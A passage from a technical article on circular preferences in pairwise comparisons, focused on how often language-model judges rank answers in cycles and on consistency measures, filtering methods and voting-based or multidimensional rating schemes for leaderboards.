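It is harder to establish how common such games are. Bertrand and colleagues fitted a model that adds a second number for each player, describing how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The fitted model was fully transitive on chess results from the website Lichess, restricted to pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. It was less transitive on results from the strategy game StarCraft II, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Both datasets consist mainly of strong players who meet often, so they provide little evidence about mismatched opponents,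 where additivity is most likely to fail.

They also hid a fifth of the results in a collection of games between computer programs and tried to predict them. Their model generally did better than Elo, but the gains were largest in games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker. This is good evidence against relying on one number per player, and weaker evidence for the claim that most real games are transitive but not additive.

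### Counting circular triads

The classic measure of a judge's consistency comes from the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*. It counts circular triads, which are triples of items whose three verdicts form a cycle. The judge must compare every pair once, without ties, but nobody has to examine the triples one by one. With n items, of which item i wins s_i comparisons, the number of circular triads is

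T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term is the total number of triples. In a consistent triple, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with s_i wins beats both others in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triples, so summing this over all items gives the number of consistent triples. Subtracting that sum from the total leaves the number of circular triples.

The coefficient of consistency, written with the Greek letter zeta, compares T with the largest number possible for n items:

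ζ = 1 − T/T_max

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. ζ is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose five items have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. They form ten triples, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9, so there is one circular triad, made up of the three items with two wins each. T_max is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

That value is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because random verdicts on five items reach a ζ of 0.8 or higher nearly a quarter of the time. They produce 2.5 circular triads on average, for a ζ of 0.5. The average ζ for random verdicts falls to 0.14 with 20 items and 0.03 with 100. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) explain this drop in *Can LLMs Rank?* by showing that, as the number of items grows, ζ approaches 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular. For random verdicts,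 r averages one-quarter at any list length, so it can be compared across lists of different lengths more directly than ζ can. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) report r in *Who can we trust?* and also show that language models' preference probabilities often fit no single Bradley–Terry scale.

The count also depends heavily on which verdict is reversed. If a judge ranks five items consistently except for one verdict, ζ is 1 when the reversed pair are neighbours, because the verdicts then fit a slightly different order. It is 0.8 when one item lies between them and 0.4 when the last item beats the first. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that with 102 items, a single reversal can create one cycle or 100. The number of cycles is therefore not the number of mistakes, though a large upset may deserve more weight than a small one.

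A high ζ also does not show that the judge is right. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has a ζ of 1 if no two answers are the same length.

Pokharel and colleagues used ζ to test three small language models on decisions about who should get housing or emergency care first. Under a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced items, r shrinks rapidly as the list grows, because most pairs are then far apart and easy to judge. With the language models, r stayed about the same, which the researchers present as a qualitative departure from Bradley–Terry. This contrast is probably little evidence about the judges, because the team varied the length by drawing random subsets from one fixed list. Such subsets have the same expected share of circular triples as the full list for any judge.

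Their method for incomplete data is more useful. If a tester chooses the pairs at random, the share of circular triads among the triples with all three verdicts is an unbiased estimate of r. In a list of 100 items, comparing 40% of the pairs completes about 6% of the triples, or more than 10,000.

### Which cycles repetition removes

A count of circular triads cannot tell a tester where the cycles come from, and the appropriate remedy depends on the source.

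| Source of the cycle | Does repeating the same comparisons remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually | More prompts |
| Many criteria | No | A separate verdict on each criterion |
| Mixed prompts | No | Separate ratings for each kind of prompt |

Suppose three answers have a true order and a judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently. The chance of a cycle is then p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 it is 21%, close to the 25% for a judge that guesses. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts per pair raises the accuracy to 92% and lowers the chance of a cycle to 7%, and further repetition brings it close to zero.

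If a judge really prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail and C to A for brevity, collecting more verdicts makes it more certain that the cycle is real. Repeating the three prompts in Condorcet's example also gives the same circular majorities, although the verdicts on any single prompt are consistent. Adding more prompts in the same proportions doesn't remove the cycle, but rating the models separately on poems, programs and summaries does.

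*Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method that repairs cycles automatically. Its guarantees hold only if a true ranking exists and most cycles come from random errors. When answers excel in different ways, such as accuracy and creativity, a cycle may correctly describe the judge's preferences, and removing it would discard information. One suggested check is to see whether the same cycle recurs across many samples, since random errors would rarely produce it consistently.

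If three items are equally good, random errors can produce a cycle even after many repetitions. The majority verdict on each pair is a coin flip, whether it comes from one comparison or 1,001, so a quarter of such triples will be circular. The margins shrink with more comparisons, though, and after 1,001 each win rate will usually be within about three percentage points of 50%. A cycle that persists with margins that small is more likely to mean that the models are tied than that the judge is inconsistent.

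## How often language-model judges rank in circles

Reported rates of circular preferences range from under 1% to 68%, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count only true cycles, which consist only of outright wins. Others also count contradictions that involve ties, or count every answer involved in a set of contradictory verdicts. On a common scale, the judges in the studies below form true cycles in roughly 0.2% to 6% of triples, compared with 25% for a judge that guesses at random.

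### Cycles and near-ties on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge answers from 20 models to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged the four preferences. For four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences contradicted one another.

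They treated any average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, which greatly affects how many triples count as non-transitive. Suppose a judge's preference is 0.53 for A over B, 0.51 for B over C and 0.52 for A over C. The order A, B, C fits all three numbers, but under the rule A beats B and both tie with C. Since A cannot be better than B if both equal C, the triple counts as non-transitive.

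The table gives the share of instructions with a contradiction, with and without the tie rule. Exact ties are rare, so almost all the contradictions counted without the rule are true cycles.

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One well ahead of two close models | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
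| Two close models well ahead of one | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most when all three models were closely matched. The same pattern appeared in an analysis of all possible triples of the 20 models.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates of 21–23% come almost entirely from near-ties. On more than 96% of instructions, its preference between at least one pair of answers flipped when the order changed. Averaging two opposite preferences gives a number near 0.5, which counts as a tie under the rule. Without the rule, each judge's rate averages about 1.3% over the four sets. This low rate does not make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge, because fixed biases can also keep verdicts consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had such biases besides its sensitivity to order, such as favoring longer answers.

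The team also measured how inconsistent the preferences were by comparing each one with the preference implied by the other two under the Bradley–Terry model. The average discrepancy was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. As written, the formula averages over individual presentations instead of first combining the two orders in which the answers are shown, so position bias can raise this measure even if the underlying preferences are consistent.

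### Position bias and reasoning aloud

Position bias can create cycles by itself. If a judge always picks the first answer and software chooses the order at random, every verdict is random and a quarter of triples are circular. Showing both orders and averaging the results turns these verdicts into ties. For GPT-4-Turbo, which had a milder bias, using both orders instead of a random one reduced contradictions by 17–44%, depending on the models being compared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it slightly increased them, because the tie rule counts the near-ties that averaging creates.

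Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, because some contradictions remained on instructions where the order of the answers never changed the winner. They suggest that the judge's criteria can be circular when answers are close. The evidence for this is thin, because in the set of three close models, only one of the 23 cycles occurred on the 217 instructions where order never mattered. Selecting those instructions also leaves out the closest answers, on which random errors are most likely.

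The team then changed the judge's prompt for the same three models. The changes included a checklist of criteria and a request for an explanation before the verdict.

| Prompt | Instructions on which order never mattered | Contradictions, no tie rule | Contradictions, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 23 | 68 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 227 | 23 | 64 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 47 | 153 |
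| Explanation first, checklist | 268 | 52 | 177 |
| Explanation first, ties allowed | 210 | 92 | 144 |
| Explanation first, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 139 | 193 |

Having GPT-4-Turbo reason aloud reduced its position bias but doubled its contradictions. Xu and colleagues think that writing explanations brings out conflicts among the judge's criteria. The increase may instead come from how preferences are scored. After writing an explanation, a model usually gives nearly all its probability to one label, so averaging four calls can no longer produce a slight preference such as 0.53. Answers of similar quality then produce more ties and abrupt reversals. This fits the finding that 46 of the 47 contradictions were on instructions where the order of the answers affected at least one preference. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models trained to reason may behave differently.

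### From single instructions to whole models

Averaging over all 805 instructions removed most of the cycles seen on single instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, the averaged results had no cycles among the 1,140 triples of models.

When the researchers used one randomly chosen presentation per comparison, a cycle appeared. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This is weak evidence of circular preferences, because the three models' round-robin ratings are within 12 points of each other. A 12-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.7%, and the standard error of a win rate over 805 instructions is up to 1.8 percentage points. The extra presentations probably helped by reducing noise in close comparisons.

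#### How the baseline changes the ranking

Although no cycles appeared between whole models, the ranking still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the fixed baseline. Only four of the 20 models had the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

Even without a cycle, the choice of baseline can change the ranking if win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the better of two models to do at least as well as the other against every opponent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. A tester who used Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would rate GPT-4-Turbo 33 points above GPT-4o, although the two tied when compared directly.

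The 20% and 61% figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. When two neighbours change places, both lose their exact rank, so four swaps among 20 models reduce agreement to 60%. Many neighbours were nearly tied in the round robin, where 10 of the 19 gaps between adjacent models were 16 points or less. A lead measured against one baseline has a standard error of about 12 points even when the models are evenly matched, so sampling error would reorder many neighbours even with a perfectly transitive judge. Small differences in rank on a fixed-baseline leaderboard therefore deserve little trust, whether intransitivity or sampling error is the more important cause.

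### What a round robin adds

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compare every pair of models in a round robin and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking from 95.0% to 96.4% with length control, and from 81.4% to 85.4% without it.

Length control made a much larger difference than the round robin. Adding it to the fixed-baseline ranking raised the correlation by 13.6 percentage points, while switching the length-controlled ranking to a round robin added only 1.4. Adding opponents cannot correct a bias that helps a model against all of them. Yi-34B, for example, ranked 17th on Arena but seventh on AlpacaEval without length control. A round robin moved it only to eighth, while length control moved it to 14th under either design.

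#### The SWIM tournament

The cheaper tournament that the team proposed is called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The judge compares the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on every instruction.
2. Software refits the ratings.
3. The new model faces the opponent with the closest rating that it has not yet met, and the software refits the ratings again.
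4. Step 3 repeats until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

Ranking 20 models with SWIM takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round robin. In 2,000 trials with random subsets of each size, both methods matched Arena's ranking better than the fixed baseline did.

SWIM saves money by concentrating on closely matched models, but GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when judging those pairs. Its schedule also depends on the current ratings, so a strong cycle could make the final order depend on which model the software happened to choose first. SWIM may have worked well partly because these data contained no such cycles. A tester with a less consistent judge should check its results against a full round robin on a few models.

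### Low averages can hide difficult documents

Averages over many prompts can hide a few on which a judge's verdicts are highly inconsistent. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looks for such cases in SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores. For each of 30 documents, four judges compared summaries by eight systems, three times per pair. The eight summaries of each document form 56 triples, and a judge could rank any of these in a circle.

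For coherence, an average of between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were circular, yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, that share reached two-thirds when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide widespread inconsistency.

Part of this contrast arises because each document has 56 triples, so even if circular triples are rare, many documents will contain at least one. The third column below shows how many documents would contain a cycle if each triple had the same independent chance of being circular.

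| Judge | Circular triples | Documents expected to have a cycle | Documents with a cycle | Circular triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% | 17 of 56 |

Llama's cycles are spread across documents about as widely as chance would predict, while Mistral's are much more concentrated. On its worst document, Mistral produced 17 circular triples. The maximum for eight summaries is 20, and random verdicts average 14. Its ranking of those summaries was therefore unusable, even though its overall rate was only 4.1%.

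Cycles would be somewhat concentrated even if errors were random, because one reversed verdict can create up to six cycles among eight summaries. Position bias may also contribute, since three verdicts per pair cannot be split equally between the two presentation orders.

In a second test, Gupta and Kumar had the judges score summaries from 1 to 5. They used human scores to calculate how wide a range around the judge's score had to be to include the human score at least 90% of the time. For fluency, the range covered nearly the whole scale. The systems' summaries were almost all fluent, so a judge had few differences to detect. This agrees with the AlpacaEval result that cycles are most common when the alternatives are close.

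### Rates that use a different denominator

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report higher violation rates in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, than those for coherence on SummEval. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. The team took the majority of three verdicts from each judge on each pair of answers.

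The definition classes some triples as "not testable". If B beats both A and C, either result between A and C would be consistent, so that comparison counts as irrelevant. A triple is testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

This choice raises the rate because every cycle is testable, but a consistent triple is testable only if the answer labelled B ranks second, which happens a third of the time when the labels are arbitrary. If the team left untestable triples out of the total, as the definition implies, a judge that guesses at random would have a rate of 50% instead of 25%. A reported rate of v then means that v/(3 − 2v) of all triples are cycles. The last column of the next table uses this conversion for the long answers and the figures without the tie rule for AlpacaEval.

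| Material | Judge | Reported rate | True cycles, share of all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.4% | 0.2–2.9% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.2–2.0% |
| SummEval, coherence | Four judges | 0.8–4.1% | 0.8–4.1% |
| Long answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Long answers | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Long answers | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 5.7% |

The remaining differences do not rank the judges, because the studies used different answers and numbers of repeated verdicts.

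### Does removing cycles improve a ranking?

A judge that produces fewer cycles does not necessarily agree with people more often. In Jahan and colleagues' test, Gemini-2.5-flash had more than three times GPT-4o's violation rate but agreed with the human preferences almost as often, 68.3% of the time compared with 69.4%.

#### Repairing the verdicts

One way to remove cycles is to reverse the fewest verdicts needed to produce a consistent order. Gupta and Kumar compared this repair with a ranking by simple win rate, using human coherence scores as the reference. The repaired ranking agreed with the human scores slightly better when Llama was the judge and slightly worse when GPT-4o-mini was. The repair made no difference for the other two judges. Each change amounted to one pair of systems changing places, out of the 28 pairs that eight systems form.

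Cycles were rare in most documents, so there was little to repair. Mistral had the most cycles of any judge, and repairing them made its verdicts consistent but no more accurate. Its Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.07 both before and after the repair, which means it ordered 15 of the 28 pairs as people did, about as many as guessing would get right.

#### Filtering a judge's training data

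Developers often train small judges on a larger model's verdicts, and the small judge may learn the larger one's contradictions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *ELSPR*. They had Qwen2.5-Max, the larger model, compare answers by 14 models in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the order changed the verdict. They then searched for tangled groups, sets of at least three answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any answer to any other.

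Within each group of answers that the judge had ranked in circles, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on all the verdicts and another on the remaining ones, then tested both on answers by seven other models.

The paper's main measure is the share of answers that belong to a tangled group. It was 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max, 64.3% for the small judge trained on everything and 50.5% for the one trained on filtered verdicts. These figures are much higher than the rates above, but a single tie can greatly increase them. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except for calling the first and last equal, all seven join one tangled group and the measure is 100%, even though 20 of the 21 verdicts fit the same order.

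The filter made the judge more consistent, and randomly discarding a fifth of the data did not have the same effect. Contradictions fell by a large amount, but average agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, on about 650 instructions. Filtering did not lower agreement for any of the five training sets, so the small gain may be real.

#### Filtering the prompts

The best evidence that removing cycles helps comes from Huang and colleagues' work on rewording prompts. They had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions. Twenty models answered all 400 prompts, and two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, compared every pair of answers. Prompts that produced more cycles also produced rankings further from Arena's.

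For each of the eight subjects, the team kept the 25 of 50 prompts with the fewest cycles of three or four models, not counting cycles made up entirely of ties. The table shows the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking, averaged over the eight subjects.

| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no filter | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Win counts, no filter | 0.87 | 0.85 |
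| Bradley–Terry, low-cycle prompts only | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Filtering beat the unfiltered Bradley–Terry fit in five of the eight subjects for each judge. For GPT-5, the largest gains were in writing and extracting information, while the humanities ranking got worse. Counting wins without any filter produced a good part of the average improvement.

The filter may work by selecting prompts that separate the models well. When all 20 models answer an easy question correctly, the judge has to choose between nearly equal answers and produces many cycles, so dropping that question removes noise. But if the cycles come from answers with different strengths, dropping the question removes a real disagreement about which model is better. The filter also favours prompts on which the judge is consistently biased, because consistent bias produces few cycles.

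The same study suggests that cycles did little damage to GPT-5's overall rankings, even without filtering. GPT-5's verdicts triggered at least one warning of a poor Bradley–Terry fit in four of the eight subjects, but the fitted ratings predicted new verdicts about as well as separate win rates for every pair did.

### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

Pokharel and colleagues showed that whether a judge produces cycles is a separate question from whether repeating the whole evaluation gives the same ranking. A method that shuffles the items at random and then reports verdicts matching that order never produces a cycle, but each run gives a different ranking. A judge could also repeat the same circular verdicts every time, so that every run gives an identical ranking despite the cycles.

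Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranked four sets of people: single adults, families and young people who needed housing, and emergency patients. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four sets. Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings on all four, but the most cycles on three. A tester who checked only one of these properties would therefore choose a different model depending on which one it was.

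How stable a ranking is depends heavily on the number of comparisons. In a simulation with 30 items, the Kendall correlation between two runs was about 0.55 when each run used a random 20% of the pairs, and it rose steadily as the runs shared more pairs. The estimated cycle rate stayed the same on average because the simulated judge had not changed. With the real data, each run used about 40% of the pairs. Rankings of longer lists were more stable because each item had more comparisons, roughly 200 in a list of 500 and 12 in a list of 30.

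More comparisons should help if the ranking changes between runs but cycles are rare. If cycles are common and the ranking is already stable, more comparisons of the same kind will mainly confirm the existing verdicts. Neither the frequency of cycles nor the stability of the ranking shows whether the ranking is correct.

### Random error or several orderings?

Random errors can produce cycle rates of a few percent even when a judge has no circular preferences. Independent errors on about 3% of pairs would be enough to produce the 2.9% rate that GPT-4-Turbo reached on close models, and errors on about 6% would be enough for the 5.7% estimated for Gemini-2.5-flash. Finding out whether the cycles are systematic requires many verdicts on the same pairs.

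In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) collected pairwise judgments from seven openly available models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

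Their test covers every model in which an item has one fixed strength and each choice adds independent random noise, including Bradley–Terry. All such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity in the long run. The test has three steps:

1. Order the items by average win rate, and for each triple A, B, C in that order, measure how far A's win rate over C falls below the larger of the other two win rates (A over B and B over C). If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 65%, the shortfall is 15 points.
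2. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve and compare their average shortfall with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each combination of prompt wording and answer order separately, so neither explains it. Depending on the model, the typical excess was between 1.1 and 5.8 percentage points for jokes and between 2.6 and 9.2 points for the car dilemmas.

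In one cycle, the open model GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is good evidence against a single ranking with independent noise. It is not a count of cycles, since a triple can violate strong transitivity while A still beats C. The simulation also approximates the unknown strengths with average win rates.

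#### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model holds several consistent orderings and draws on one of them for each answer. Mixing these orderings can produce circular preferences, just as voters with consistent rankings can produce a circular majority in Condorcet's paradox. The researchers' statistical model gives each ordering a weight and its own Bradley–Terry strengths, and allows for some random choices. The evenness of the weights suggests that the language models used the equivalent of one to five orderings per task.

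Some of these orderings seem to reflect different values, and others seem to reflect confusion about facts. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two orderings that together accounted for 41% of its choices, and 41st in its main ordering. Denver is the 19th largest American city. Averaging these orderings gives Denver a middling position that it holds in none of them.

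The team hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest, to check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and car dilemmas, and small or absent on populations and jokes. Choosing between jokes is the task closest to judging open-ended answers, so the evidence that this explanation applies to LLM judges is weaker than the evidence against simple noise.

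Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that random errors correlated across items could look like several orderings, and that nothing outside the choices confirms that the orderings exist. A judge that weighs several criteria at once could also violate strong transitivity. A further check would be to add up the three win rates around a cycle, since a total reliably above 2 would rule out a mixture of orderings.

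If the mixture account is right for a judge, a single verdict depends on which of several orderings the judge happened to use, and asking the same question many times gives a precise average across those orderings. Two runs could then disagree about a hypothesis or an essay even if neither contains a careless error.

### Comparisons with people and newer judges

Most of the human data in these studies cannot contain cycles, so it cannot show whether people who judged every pair separately would form fewer of them than language models do on the same material. AlpacaEval's human labels cover only two answers per instruction, and a cycle needs at least three. SummEval's annotators scored each summary on a scale, and scores always give a consistent order. Most of the preferences in LFQA-HP-1M come from the number of votes that comments received on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and vote counts also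 give a consistent order.

The car dilemmas are a partial comparison, because people chose between two options at a time. Chawla and colleagues found three orderings in the pooled human choices, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ordering with the largest weight favored children and pregnant women, and the second favored people of high status. These human orderings may reflect disagreements between people, whereas the orderings the team found for a language model all come from one model.

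Evidence on recent judges is also limited. GPT-5 is the newest judge of written answers in these studies, and most of the others date from 2023 to 2025. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested include two from 2026, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. On jokes, Gemma's excess shortfall was 1.1 points and Qwen's was 1.7, both among the smaller ones in the study. Qwen's was 8.6 points on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 on city populations, so the same model can be almost perfectly consistent on one task and clearly inconsistent on another.

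## Ranking methods that do not need a single consistent order

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every order of the three contradicts at least one result. A leaderboard's publisher can use a rule to choose which result to contradict, describe the cycle with a model that gives each competitor more than one number, or decline to rank the three against each other. Publishing Bradley–Terry ratings amounts to the first option, because in a round robin those ratings rank competitors by total wins.

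### Voting rules on one table

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and its voting rules can also rank models from their comparison results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposed ranking AI systems this way, treating each task or comparison as a vote.

Suppose four models play 100 comparisons per pair. Each row shows a model's wins against the model in each column.

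| | A | B | C | D | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| B | 40 | – | 70 | 55 | 165 |
| C | 40 | 30 | – | 55 | 125 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 45 | – | 160 |

A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, so the table contains a cycle.

Copeland's rule counts how many opponents each model beats. A and B beat two each, and C and D beat one each.

Borda's rule gives a model one point for each competitor ranked below it on each ballot. If each comparison is treated as a ballot, a model's score is its number of wins, so B comes first. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order, with B 26 rating points above average, D 18 above, A at the average and C 44 below.

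The minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of pair results whose reversal removes every cycle. Here it contains only D's win over A, and reversing that result gives the order A, B, C, D. The Kemeny rule counts individual verdicts instead of pair results. The order A, B, C, D contradicts 270 of the 600 verdicts, including the 70 that D won against A. The order D, A, B, C contradicts two pair results, but both were 55–45, so it contradicts only 250 verdicts.

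The Schulze method compares chains of wins, and a chain's strength is its smallest margin. D beats A by 40 and A beats B by 20, so this chain from D to B has a strength of 20. B beats D directly by 10, and no chain from B to D is stronger. D therefore ranks above B, although B won their direct comparison.

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied |
| Borda, Bradley–Terry | B, D, A, C |
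| Fewest pair results reversed | A, B, C, D |
| Kemeny (fewest verdicts contradicted) | D, A, B, C |
| Schulze | D, A, B, C |

Three of the four models lead under at least one rule. The rules differ mainly in how they treat margins. With 100 comparisons per pair, a 55–45 result is only one standard error from even, so both of D's losses could be due to chance. Copeland's rule gives them the same weight as a 70–30 result, while Kemeny and Schulze give them little. This is a reason to prefer rules that use margins when data are scarce.

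The rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, player 1 narrowly beats both rivals but player 2 has the most wins overall, so Borda and Bradley–Terry put player 2 first. Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze put player 1 first, because they always favour a Condorcet winner, an option that wins every head-to-head comparison.

Borda's rule has a different advantage. If two separate sets of prompts produce the same winner, the combined set does too. No deterministic rule can guarantee both this and that a Condorcet winner comes first, so a tester has to decide which matters more.

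#### Computing the Kemeny order

Finding the Kemeny order can take a long time. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranked 16 candidates and cites the 2.1 × 10^13 possible orders as the reason for using an approximation, soft Condorcet optimisation. This method comes from Lanctot, Larson and colleagues' *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024). It gives each candidate a rating and replaces the count of contradicted verdicts with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise. For lists of up to ten options, it ordered on average at most 4.3% of pairs differently from the exact solution.

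A standard method finds the best order exactly without checking every possible order. It builds the best order of a large set from the best orders of smaller sets, which takes roughly 16 × 2^16 steps, or about a million, for 16 candidates. But exact search becomes impractical for a general leaderboard with hundreds of models.

### Models that represent the cycle

A voting rule produces an order but no longer shows that there was a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, kept that information by adding a cyclic term to the rating difference. In the simplest version of their multidimensional Elo, each competitor has a log-strength s and two further numbers, x and y:

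log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + (x_i y_j − y_i x_j)

Exchanging i and j reverses the sign of the expression, so the two win probabilities still add up to 1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three have the same s, and ordinary Elo predicts 50% for every matchup. The pairs (0.99, 0) for A, (−0.49, 0.86) for B and (−0.49, −0.86) for C reproduce the cycle. For A against B, the cyclic term is 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49) = 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% win rate.

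Balduzzi and colleagues tested the model on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The table shows three that form a cycle. Two are AlphaGo versions, one with a network that evaluates positions (value) and the other with a network that proposes moves (policy). The third is Zen, an independent program.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
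| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The richer model predicts the right winner in all three, but it also has more freedom to fit the data, with up to 24 adjustable numbers (three for each of the eight programs) for 28 pairs. With only three competitors, it can reproduce any set of win rates exactly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the cycle is real. Predicting games left out of the fit would be a better test.

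#### Rank-two preferences

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, use a more compact model without a separate rating:

log-odds that i beats j = x_i y_j − y_i x_j

A table of log-odds with this form has rank two. If every y equals 1, the formula becomes x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model, but other values of y can produce cycles.

Treating each pair of numbers as an arrow on a plane gives a quick way to find the Kemeny order when each pair is weighted by its log-odds. The next table shows an example from the paper, with the items renamed.

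| Arrow | x | y | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | −3 | 323° |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 72° |
| R | −3 | −4 | 233° |
| S | 0 | 2 | 90° |
| Closing arrow | −2 | 2 | 135° |

The closing arrow is the one that makes all the arrows add up to zero. Going anticlockwise from it, the items appear in the order R, P, Q, S, and no other order has a higher likelihood. This order contradicts two of the six pair results, while P, Q, S, R contradicts only one, R's win over P. But that win has log-odds of 25, compared with 5 and 6 for the two results that R, P, Q, S contradicts. In random simulations, the order that contradicted the fewest pair results differed from the most likely order in 15% of cases with four items and 64% of cases with 32.

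Liu and colleagues also tried the method on LLM judges' scores for answers to Arena-Hard prompts. They made 3,600 small tables of results, each covering seven systems of similar ability, five questions and one judge. Just over a third of the tables contained a cycle. The judges had scored every answer separately, so their preferences were consistent on each question and the cycles came from combining questions, as in Condorcet's example.

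On the tables with cycles, the method's shortfall from the best possible likelihood score was 44% smaller than Borda's and about 37% smaller than Bradley–Terry's. Copeland and Schulze did better on the tables without cycles, and Copeland was slightly ahead across all the tables. The score measures how well an order fits the judges' verdicts, not whether people would agree with the order. The method is a shortcut, and it is unnecessary for seven systems because exact search took less than half a second even for 18.

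The method may be more useful for reducing noise. When the simulated preferences were rank two, it came closer to them than the exact best order for the noisy data did in 69% of cases with four comparisons per pair, and in 86% with 64. However, the method needs results for every pair, which large leaderboards rarely have.

### Equilibrium ratings and the effect of copies

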